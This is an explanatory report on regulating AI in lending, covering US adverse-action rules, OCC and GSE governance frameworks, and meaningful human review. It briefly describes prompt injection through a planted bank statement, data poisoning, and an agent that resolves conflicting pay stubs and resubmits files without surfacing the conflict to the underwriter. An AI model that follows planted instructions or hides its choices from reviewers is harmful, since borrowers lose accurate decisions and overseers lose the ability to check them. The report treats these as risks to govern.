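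The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary advises against listing more than four reasons. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

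The commentary also requires the reasons to reflect how the lender reached its decision. At the personal lender with 1,000 applications, the 150 people whom software declined must receive reasons drawn from the factors the model scored. If one automatic rule caused the refusal, the notice must give the specific fact that triggered it. The 90 people whom underwriters declined had scores in a middle band, so their reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. The underwriter's reasons must be things the underwriter actually looked at, so an underwriter who merely accepted the system's recommendation cannot truthfully add any.

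How much this helps an applicant depends on the error. When software misread monthly pay of $5,200 as $520, a rule on debt and income caused the refusal, so the notice might read "excessive obligations in relation to income", which appears on the regulation's sample form. This probably satisfies the law, and the lender doesn't have to print the $520 figure. An applicant with no debts would be puzzled enough to call, but one with a car loan and a student loan might believe it. The EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet would help the same person more, because the company would have to show which data it used.

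A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor, and the commentary accepts more than one way to identify the main reasons, meaning the factors that hurt the applicant most. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants. Suppose an applicant earned 10 points for length of credit history and 20 for income. If people who only just passed averaged 35 and 30, the gaps are 25 and 10, and credit history is the main reason. If all applicants averaged 25 and 40, the gaps are 15 and 20, and income is the main reason. Either notice would be lawful, but they would point the applicant to different remedies.

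A machine-learning model usually has no points to compare, so the lender needs additional software to estimate how much each factor moved the score. Different methods can rank the factors differently. The commentary allows any method that produces results substantially similar to those of the two it describes. Someone at the lender still has to choose the method and check that its reasons match what the model does, or the lender may send thousands of notices with the wrong reasons.

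### What remains of the CFPB's guidance on AI denials

The CFPB once published two circulars that applied these rules to AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the sample form if it did not fit. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

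The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025), a summary by an accounting firm, includes the 2023 circular in the same batch.

The withdrawal did not remove the duty that the circulars interpreted, because that duty comes from the act and Regulation B. Neither makes an exception for complicated software, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone still breaks the law if it sends a vague or invented reason. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau's notice did not question the content of any of the 67 withdrawn documents. The bureau withdrew them because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance, and it left open whether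 to reinstate some.

The lender no longer has a clear public warning of how the bureau would treat such a case. An applicant who sues can still rely on the act but can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current view.

### Discrimination without intent

The CFPB made a larger change to Regulation B in 2026, when it removed the "effects test" for disparate impact. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. For example, a model might lower applicants' scores for gaps in employment, which leads to more rejections of women who took time off to raise children. Under the effects test, the lender might have had to justify this practice even if nobody intended the result.

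The CFPB's final rule, published on 22 April 2026, removed the effects test effective 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons.

Federal agencies had already begun to act on the new view. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and instead looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Cooley reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair lending examinations.

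It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the act, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes. The NCLC, which helps represent them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The rule appears to have still been in force in early December.

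Mortgage lenders have a separate reason to keep checking for disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB cannot change that by amending Regulation B. Some state laws allow such claims too.

Disparate impact is hard for human reviewers to catch because it rarely shows in a single file. An underwriter who reads one application sees an employment gap and a plausible reason to refuse. Finding the pattern requires comparing results across many applicants, and the federal legal pressure to do so is now weaker for credit cards and personal loans. If an underwriter makes low-side overrides for white applicants but refuses them to similar Black applicants, that may still be evidence of intentional discrimination.

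### The rule on automated home valuations

The closest thing in US federal law to a binding oversight rule for lending models is a rule on automated home valuations. Congress called for it in 2010, and six agencies, including the CFPB and the three main bank regulators, issued the final version in 2024. It took effect on 1 October 2025. It covers banks and nonbank lenders that use an automated valuation model to help decide on a mortgage secured by the borrower's main home.

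The lender must have policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, and comply with laws against discrimination. These must also require random sample testing and reviews. The rule also covers models used to decide whether to waive an appraisal before a mortgage is sold, so it matters for loans on which Fannie Mae accepts a value without an appraisal. It does not apply when a certified appraiser uses a model while preparing an appraisal.

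A random sample can include mistakes a model makes with high confidence, which referral misses. If a model overvalues houses beside a new highway and nothing in its data reveals the problem, the lender might find the error by comparing a random sample of the model's estimates with later sale prices or independent appraisals.

The rule sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, because the agencies wanted lenders to adapt their controls to their size and the risk of their business. It also doesn't require a person to approve each estimate. But a lender that did no testing would violate it. No equivalent federal rule requires random testing of the model that predicts whether the borrower will repay.

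### Model risk guidance for banks

Banks' credit models have long fallen under guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. For 15 years, the main guidance was the document that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. One of its central ideas was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who did not build the model and have enough influence to get it changed.

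On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. The OCC published the new text with its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2. It still covers how banks should develop, validate, monitor and govern models, including ones they buy, but the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. In its news release, the OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

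Banks must still operate safely and obey the law, and an examiner can object to a model that causes losses or illegal loan refusals. However, the examiner cannot object solely because the bank departed from the guidance.

The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The bulletin had discussed how banks should monitor overrides.

The April guidance leaves out much of the software that lenders are now adding. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This clearly covers a model that predicts default, but not a rules engine that only applies fixed conditions. A mistyped debt-to-income threshold in a rules engine would therefore be outside the guidance. The agencies also excluded agentic AI and generative AI, which includes the language models that summarize loan files. They described both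 as "novel and rapidly evolving" and planned to request public comments on banks' use of AI.

That left banks to work out how to oversee these systems under their other procedures. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that every department, from procurement to internal audit, would have to update its assumptions. It asked whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call, which many banks probably could not do.

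### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) introduced an AI framework for bank examiners. US federal agencies have used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean all AI since an executive order of September 2026, so the term can refer to an ordinary credit model. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

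The framework expressly covers credit decisions, but it is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Together, the two OCC documents treat the software in a lending office as follows.

| Software | April guidance on model risk | November framework for examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts default | Covered | Less relevant, because the April principles apply |
| Rules engine with fixed conditions | Excluded | May matter if it can start transactions |
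| Language model that summarizes files | Excluded | Main focus |
| Agent that contacts borrowers or changes files | Excluded | Main focus |

The OCC groups the framework's 16 components into six "pillars": purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Suppose a national bank uses an agent to collect missing documents from mortgage applicants, correct figures in their files and resubmit the files to Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU).

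To assess the agent's purpose, an examiner would consider what the bank permits it to do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank may document the agent's intended and forbidden tasks, the data it can access and when human review is needed. The document might allow this agent to write to a borrower about a missing pay stub but not to change the income figure without approval.

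Risk concerns what happens if the agent makes a mistake. A duplicate letter is a nuisance, but a wrong income figure could lead the bank to refuse a good borrower or to sell Fannie Mae a loan that does not meet its rules. The factors include how serious the decision is, whether anyone can reverse it, how sensitive the data are and how fully the bank can explain the result.

The control pillar covers human review, data quality, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity and parts of model risk management that remain useful for these systems. The agent's access to other software is a security concern. If an attacker hid instructions in an uploaded bank statement and the agent followed them, the attacker could edit files through the agent.

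Morrison Foerster describes an oversight component that covers who monitors the agent and who answers for it. Under this component, the board and senior managers may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This matters for the document agent, which could succeed 99% of the time and still replace a correct income with a wrong one in a few cases.

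To assess resilience, the examiner would look at how the bank detects a failure, stops the agent and keeps processing loans without it. A plan to return to manual work is of little use if the bank no longer has enough loan processors to do it. Assurance means evidence from testing, records, vendor checks and internal audit that the controls still work. The bank may test an important or highly autonomous system more rigorously than a minor one.

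### Human involvement and risk tiers

The OCC distinguishes between a person in the loop, who approves an output before use, and a person on the loop, who must be able to intervene in practice. An employee who can watch the document agent on a screen but has to ask another department to stop it may not count as on the loop if the agent can resubmit 200 files in the meantime.

The framework lets a bank choose either kind of control for credit decisions, based on the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily someone can undo the action, and the volume of work. These factors can conflict. A bank that makes 50,000 card decisions a day cannot have an underwriter approve each one, which favors monitoring. But at that volume, a faulty rule could lead the bank to refuse thousands of people before anyone notices, so the monitoring has to catch errors quickly.

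The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers, with stronger controls for the riskier ones. The OCC says classification may depend on the potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how far the power to act has passed from people to software) and the degree of human oversight. It does not depend on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

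On this basis, a lending office would rank software that automatically declines applicants above a language model that drafts training materials, even if the language model is far more advanced. Software that summarizes loan files for underwriters is harder to rank, because it doesn't formally make the decision but its omissions can determine the result.

Counting human oversight in the classification can make a use look less risky than it is. Suppose a bank puts its file-summarizing software in a lower tier because an underwriter reviews every file. If the underwriter approves almost everything without checking, the tier is too low, and the bank may have fewer other controls to catch the software's errors. It would be safer to classify the use as if nobody were reviewing it, and then consider whether the review actually reduces the risk. The OCC's method allows this but does not require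 it.

The framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. Most of the framework's suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks will probably still study it closely, because it gives them a good idea of what an examiner might ask about.

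### Borrowers and the case for existing controls

The OCC reasons that AI mostly changes risks banks already know how to manage. A wrong credit decision is a credit risk whether a person or a program made it, and an illegal refusal is a compliance risk. Banks should therefore identify how AI contributes to each existing risk and control it there. They need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category. The OCC also expects AI to expand access to credit and help banks serve customers faster and more consistently. It plans to update the framework as the technology changes.

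This approach has merit because a bank already has people who check credit losses, handle complaints and test compliance with Regulation B. A new AI department might duplicate their work or understand lending less well. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 OCC report that took a similar approach, discussing AI in terms of fraud and cyberattacks, which banks faced long before language models.

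Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued on 23 November 2026 that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that the framework does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's AI work, asked how a bank that cannot explain a denial can claim its processes are credible.

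The criticism is stronger on discrimination than on explanations. Regulation B already requires specific reasons, and the framework's compliance component recognizes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations and can make an outcome harder to explain. The framework therefore does not permit vague notices. But the OCC issued it a few months after the effects test was removed from Regulation B and after deferring its own fair lending examinations. With less federal checking for unintended discrimination, a framework of suggestions does little to protect a group of applicants whom a model wrongly refuses.

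Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models. Audits could find problems that a notice would not, because each refused applicant sees only one decision. To cover these applicants, an audit would have to include refused applications as well as approved loans.

Phillip Basil, who directs the group's work on economic growth and financial stability, further objected that the framework omits the basic principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. This seems partly right. The framework does discuss boards and accountable executives, but as arrangements a bank may adopt, which is weaker than stating that they are responsible. Basil also objected that the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category. It tells examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, but its governance component suggests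 that the board may establish one. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the separate appetite is optional, but a bank could reasonably wonder which approach its examiner will prefer.

LeFlore gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all and called on the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to take AI's risks seriously too.

### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require

Companies that are not banks make more than half of US mortgages, and the OCC does not examine them. Most need to sell their loans, however, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can set conditions for buying them. A company approved to sell them loans or collect payments on those loans (a seller/servicer) agrees by contract to follow their rules. If it breaks the rules, it may have to buy back loans, and in serious cases it can lose its approval. These rules therefore have more force than the OCC's framework,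 even though they come from a private contract.

Freddie Mac expanded the AI requirements in its Seller/Servicer Guide through Bulletin 2025-16, effective 3 March 2026. Fannie Mae followed on 8 April with *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a letter to lenders numbered LL-2026-04, which took effect on 6 August. Both sets of requirements apply to AI used in making or servicing the loans concerned, and both borrow from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. NIST's framework is normally voluntary, but a seller/servicer must follow the parts that its contract repeats.

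| Subject | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Transparent policies for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, put into effective use | Policies on developing, using and maintaining AI, communicated to the staff concerned |
| Accountable people | Defined roles, with trained people who have the authority to manage AI risks | One or more owners, who review the policies at least once a year |
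| Monitoring | Continuing monitoring and regular audits, including for security threats | Measurement and management of risks, with no detailed monitoring schedule |
| Vendors | The seller/servicer remains responsible for work it outsources | Oversight of vendors' and subcontractors' AI that is at least as protective |
| Disclosure on request | Information about its AI use and safeguards | Types of AI, purpose and manner of use, safeguards, and anything else Fannie Mae requires |
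| Human review of each loan | Not required by the AI rules | Not required by the AI rules |

The two companies have similar policy requirements. Fannie Mae requires policies that incorporate "the characteristics of trustworthy and ethical AI/ML" but does not list those characteristics. NIST's list includes reliability, security, privacy, explainability and fairness, which is a sensible starting point for a lender. Fannie Mae's letter does not define AI or machine learning either. A language model that drafts letters to borrowers is clearly included, but a lender could argue that a rules engine or an old document scanner is not. Since Fannie Mae can ask about any of them, it is easier to include the doubtful cases than to defend leaving them out.

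Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac differ more in how they assign responsibility to people. Fannie Mae's "owner" is responsible for implementing and reviewing the policies, but not for any particular loan. A compliance manager could do that job without opening a loan file. Freddie Mac is more demanding. It wants the people who manage AI risk to have clear responsibilities, and it wants different people to hold duties that could conflict. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on how many loans the software processes should not be the only one judging whether it works.

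Freddie Mac is also stricter about monitoring. It expects companies to watch their AI for threats such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a system learns from or relies on. Fannie Mae's letter requires companies to measure and manage AI risks, and its separate security rules also apply. But the only fixed interval in the letter is the annual review of policies. A lender could review a good policy every year and still not notice that its document reader had started misreading pay stubs.

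The vendor clause may matter most to small lenders, since many buy nearly all their software. Fannie Mae's letter requires a lender to manage a vendor's use of AI under protections at least as strong as the lender's own duties to Fannie Mae. A small lender may have little power to make a large software company disclose how its system works, so it needs to settle what the vendor will disclose before signing the contract. If Fannie Mae later asks about the system, the lender must answer "promptly".

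Neither set of AI rules gives borrowers any direct rights. Fannie Mae can ask a lender what AI it used and why, but the nurse whose application the lender refused cannot use the letter to demand the same answer and has to rely on Regulation B instead.

The AI rules also leave in place the underwriter's existing duties on DU loans, but those duties cover loans the lender wants to sell. If the lender's own software declines an applicant at the first screening, neither company's AI rules require a person to look at the file.

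## What makes a human review real?

A borrower's rights can depend on whether the person who reviewed the loan file had a meaningful part in the decision. In the EU and the UK, a lending decision is still solely automated if an underwriter only clicks through the software's result. Such a review is nominal, meaning that it formally takes place but cannot, or in practice does not, change the decision.

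Regulators word their tests for meaningful involvement differently, but the tests amount to five conditions. The reviewer needs authority to change the decision, competence, access to the evidence behind the output, enough time, and freedom from pressure to agree. Most of the tests spell out the first three but barely mention time or pressure. This is a serious gap, because a lender can take away a reviewer's time or independence through ordinary staffing and pay decisions, without changing its written procedures.

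### The regulators' tests

Under European data protection authorities' shared guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers the reviewers, the design of the software, the working process and how it is managed. If reviewers have no room to judge which information matters, the decision may still count as solely automated. The regulator published a final version in July 2025, and its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives loan applications as an example of where the guidance applies.

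The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria for a real human review. The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The review should meet these criteria for every decision before the lender acts on it. If staff at the personal lender with 1,000 applications checked 30 of its 150 automatic declines, the other 120 would still be solely automated.

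The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May, and the guidance still appears to be a draft (ICO, 2026). It will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026).

California exempts most consumer loans from its rules, but its definition of human involvement is a useful summary of what makes a review real. According to the National Law Review, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyze it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that this definition determines which technology the rules cover. A business whose reviewers don't meet the definition therefore has to comply with the rules.

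The table compares these tests with the abilities that Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act requires.

| Condition | EU data protection guidance | UK draft guidance | California | AI Act, Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it | Ability to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system |
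| Competence | Required | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Understanding the system and interpreting its output |
| Evidence | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors | The output and other relevant information | Tools for interpreting the output; borrower's documents not mentioned |
| Time | A factor in the Dutch guidance | Review must precede the decision; no mention of how long it takes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
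| Freedom from pressure | A factor in the Dutch guidance | Not among the five criteria | Not mentioned | Awareness of automation bias only |

Article 14(4) concerns what a reviewer can do, while the UK and California tests also concern what the reviewer actually does. A well-trained underwriter who can override the system but never opens the applicant's documents could have every ability in Article 14(4) and still fail the other two tests.

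Under the UK draft, software that merely applies a rule set by a person does not make a "decision". The ICO's example is a shop's system that rejects types of payment card the shop does not take. A lender could argue that the same is true of software that automatically declines applicants under a fixed debt-to-income limit. That argument looks weak, because the software has to analyze the applicant's finances to apply the limit, and the ICO gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a decision with significant effects.

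In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions such as suspending drivers suspected of fraud, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, CNIL. The case was legally easy because no person took part in those decisions. It would be much harder to judge a lender whose underwriters glance at every file.

It is hard to know how many firms are in that position. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a UK government survey in which 84% of organizations using AI reported checking its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The figures are self-reported, and "checking" could mean reading the documents or glancing at a score.

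### Authority, competence and evidence

Suppose an underwriter had reviewed the application on which software misread monthly pay of $5,200 as $520, instead of the software declining it automatically. An underwriter with authority could correct the income, run the application again and approve the loan. In some systems, the underwriter could only add a comment. In others, a manager has to agree to every reversal, and underwriters learn that this manager never does. An underwriter can also see the file too late to use that authority, for example if the software sends refusal letters overnight and the underwriter sees the file the next morning.

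Competence includes knowing what the software's labels mean. In Tiwari's prototype, most applicants labeled a likely default at the cutoff would repay. Even an underwriter with 20 years of experience would misjudge files near the cutoff if they read "likely default" as "will probably default." Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers meaningful review generally easy to organize for systems with fixed rules, which a person can check by hand, but harder for machine learning.

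The underwriter also has to see more than the data the software used. If the screen shows only the extracted figure of $520, the underwriter relies on the same wrong number as the model. The pay stub would reveal the error in seconds. The Dutch draft gives a similar example, in which a misplaced comma produces a huge amount that an algorithm flags as fraud and a person recognizes as a typo. In another, an address field is blank because the person's address is protected, which a reviewer might learn only by contacting the person.

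More information is not always better. Asking for more documents delays the applicant and can feel like an accusation. Reviewers often should not collect certain facts, such as those about health. They also bring their own prejudices to whatever they read.

The same conditions apply when a refused applicant asks for a human review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends giving the reviewer the original facts behind the decision and anything new the applicant supplies. The lender normally has one month to respond. If reviewers regularly reverse the software's decisions, the software may have a fault that the lender needs to fix.

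### Time

Eight reviewers who each work six hours a day have a total of 2,880 minutes to review files. If the system refers 240 files a day, they can spend an average of 12 minutes on each, which falls to 6 if the volume doubles and the lender hires nobody.

Most files get less time than the average suggests. Suppose one file in six needs 30 minutes, perhaps because the applicant is self-employed and has sent two years of tax returns. On a normal day these 40 files take 1,200 minutes, which leaves 8.4 minutes for each of the other 200. When volume doubles, the 80 difficult files take 2,400 minutes and the remaining 400 get 72 seconds each. In that time a reviewer can read a score and a recommendation, but can hardly open a pay stub and compare it with the file.

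The reviewers could insist on spending 12 minutes on each file and let the others wait. After ten working days they would have 2,400 unread files, or ten days' work, and a US lender would soon have trouble meeting the 30-day limit for decisions. To avoid a backlog at that pace, the lender would need 16 reviewers or half as many referrals. Cutting referrals is cheaper and protects the quality of the remaining reviews, but it leaves the other applicants to the software.

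No regulator's test sets a minimum number of minutes for a review, and a single figure would not suit both a $2,000 personal loan and a mortgage. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the regulator believes time constraints and unclear interfaces can significantly affect outcomes. A lender can find its own minimum by timing some careful reviews, then compare it with the time per review that its staffing allows.

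### Pressure to agree

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an insurance intermediary that tells both its software designers and its human assessors not to decide in policyholders' favor too often. Pressure at a lender is usually less blatant. An underwriter might have to write a half-page memo to override the system but only click once to agree. If each file is allotted 6 minutes, a 5-minute memo leaves one minute for everything else. A manager might also question every override but no agreements.

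Underwriters are also more likely to be blamed for bad approvals than for bad refusals. If an underwriter approves a loan against the software's advice and the borrower defaults, the lender knows whose decision it was. But nobody finds out when an underwriter follows the software and refuses someone who would have repaid. A cautious underwriter will therefore tend to agree with refusals, even if no manager has asked for that. A bonus for each completed loan can have the opposite effect by encouraging low-side overrides, in which the underwriter approves a loan the software would refuse.

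A precise number can also make a reviewer give up a sound opinion. The Dutch draft gives the example of an interviewer who doubts a job applicant's leadership, then learns that an algorithm rated it 9 based on the cover letter. An underwriter who thinks a freelancer's income is steady may feel just as uncomfortable disputing a predicted risk of 31%.

In 2019 the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The 2026 criteria mention discretion and authority but omit this point, which would be worth restoring in the final version.

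### Which files to refer

Lenders usually send applications with mid-range scores to human reviewers and let software decide the rest. Reviewers then spend their time on cases where a small change in the facts could change the result. This method misses the $520 applicant, whose score falls outside that range.

Referring larger loans to human reviewers limits the lender's losses, but software would decide most applications for smaller loans. A small loan to repair a car can matter as much to the applicant as a large loan does to someone richer.

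Sending every decline to a person would catch the misread income if the reviewer looked at the pay stub. It would also raise the personal lender's referrals from 230 to 380. If all 380 arrived in one day, the eight reviewers' time per file would fall from 12.5 minutes to about 7.6. A lender that cannot review every decline could send a random sample to reviewers instead. This could reveal a fault in the document reader, but the declines outside the sample would still not be human decisions.

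A lender can also refer the files on which the model is least certain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure this with entropy. If p is the predicted probability of default, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when the predicted risk is 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the risk is 50%. The lender picks a threshold, and any prediction with entropy above it triggers special treatment. A threshold of 0.9 covers every applicant with a predicted risk between about 32% and 68%.

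Using entropy to choose files for human review can select the wrong ones. Entropy measures uncertainty about whether the applicant will default, not about whether to lend. The two match in the paper's hypothetical model because it divides applicants at a 50% chance of default. With a cutoff of 23%, as in Tiwari's prototype, an applicant at the cutoff has an entropy of only about 0.78. A lender that referred applicants above 0.9 would skip the closest decisions and refer people well inside the range it normally declines. A lender with a low cutoff would do better to measure how far each applicant is from that cutoff.

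Entropy also combines two kinds of uncertainty. A prediction may be uncertain because the model has little data about the applicant, in which case an underwriter can ask for bank statements. It may also be uncertain because nobody can know whether the applicant will lose a job next year. A reviewer can do little about the second kind, so referring the case only adds a delay.

### When referral burdens some groups more

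Past discrimination and thin credit histories leave models with less reliable data on some groups, so predictions about those groups are more often uncertain. Suppose 200 of the personal lender's 1,000 applicants belong to such a group. If the system refers 35% of them and 20% of the other 800, underwriters receive 70 files from the group and 160 from everyone else. The group makes up 20% of applicants but about 30% of referrals. Its members wait longer on average, and their results depend more on which underwriter reads the file.

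Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions when a person makes the final decision. Under "selective abstention", the software withholds its prediction and the person decides without it. Under "selective friction", the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty.

They argue that withholding the prediction is legally riskier under the UK's Equality Act 2010. An uncertainty threshold is probably not direct discrimination, because uncertainty is too loosely connected with race or sex. It could be indirect discrimination, the UK counterpart of disparate impact, unless the lender can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The lender's aim would be to make fewer mistakes, but it would have to explain why it did not choose a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating the model for the affected group,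 setting different thresholds for different groups, or using the flag. The case against the lender is stronger if the extra uncertainty comes from poor calibration that the lender could have corrected.

The flag keeps everyone in the same process and preserves a prediction that may still be useful. But the paper acknowledges that a loan officer may see the flag and refuse an applicant whom the model cautiously predicted would repay. The officer might have information the model lacks, be prejudiced, or simply distrust a flagged prediction. If such refusals happen more often to a protected group, the flag harms the people it was supposed to help. Sargeant and colleagues are pessimistic about overrides in general, partly because of research by Angelova and colleagues, but that research examined bail judges and is weaker evidence about lenders.

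Under UK law, a lender can avoid the duties attached to automated decisions by having a person meaningfully review them, but it may breach the Equality Act if that reviewer's overrides disproportionately harm a protected group.

The argument against withholding predictions seems right for lenders whose staff decide every case, but it applies less well to lenders that approve and decline most people automatically. Applicants the software would have approved lose time when they are referred to staff, and may lose the loan, while those it would have declined get a second chance. To find out whether referral burdens a group overall, the lender would need to know what the software would have done with each referred file. The paper's credit example is hypothetical and does not measure this.

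### What the reviewer sees, and when

An underwriter who sees the software's recommendation first may spend the review looking for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is for the underwriter to read the documents and record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. This gives the lender a more independent opinion, although the referral itself still suggests to the underwriter that the case is borderline. The underwriter can then consider the recommendation before making the final decision.

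This takes longer, so a lender might do it only for some files. It is also hard to fit into US mortgage lending, where the underwriter works from a findings report that begins with the recommendation. A lender could still ask the underwriter to verify income and debts before opening the report.

The explanation shown to the underwriter should make the model's output easy to check. For example, "Monthly income: $520, from page 3 of the pay stub", shown next to an image of that page, lets the underwriter spot a mistake that they might miss if the screen said only "Income too low". Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct, so a persuasive explanation could make the review worse.

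Lenders also need to limit warnings. If a lender refers files because they are uncertain and then puts a yellow flag on every one, the underwriter learns nothing from the flag. A note explaining the uncertainty would be more helpful, for example that the applicant has only eight months of credit history.

### Second signatures and records

A second signature makes most sense where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, as with a very large loan, or where the first reviewer has a motive to bend the rules, as when someone paid per loan makes a low-side override. But requiring one for every override and never for an agreement makes it easier to agree with the AI than to override it. A lender could avoid this by sending some agreements to a second person too.

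The second reviewer needs to look at the evidence, not just the first reviewer's conclusion, or the lender has only added another nominal review. If 40 of the 240 daily files need a second 12-minute review, those reviews take up 480 minutes of the eight reviewers' combined time each day, and the first review of each file shrinks from 12 minutes to 10.

A good record of an override includes the system's recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the reason, the supporting evidence, and the time. "Underwriter discretion" explains little, but a reason such as "Pay stub shows $5,200, system recorded $520" lets someone else check the decision and fix the document reader.

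Sargeant and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. They think this is probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping, though they want more research on which kinds of record improve decisions. It also makes agreeing as much work as disagreeing. Reviewers may paste the same sentence into every file, so a short field naming the document they relied on may work better than a long one.

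Lenders should record corrections separately from overrides. If the underwriter corrects a figure from $520 to $5,200 and runs the application again, the software may recommend approval. If the underwriter agrees, the file shows no override, even though the review changed the result. A lender that counts only overrides would miss some of its reviewers' most useful work.

### When an agent has done the work

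Everything so far assumes that the reviewer looks at one output, such as a score. An AI agent, however, may have taken a dozen steps before the underwriter opens the file. It might have sorted the nurse's documents, found two conflicting pay stubs, chosen one, updated the income, written to her employer, and resubmitted the loan to Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. The underwriter sees a tidy file with an approval recommendation and no sign of the conflict between the pay stubs, which a careful person would have wanted to know about.

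Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes 12 steps on each file and gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 11% of files will have at least one mistake. That is roughly 27 of the 240 files a day. An underwriter with 12 minutes per file has one minute to check each step.

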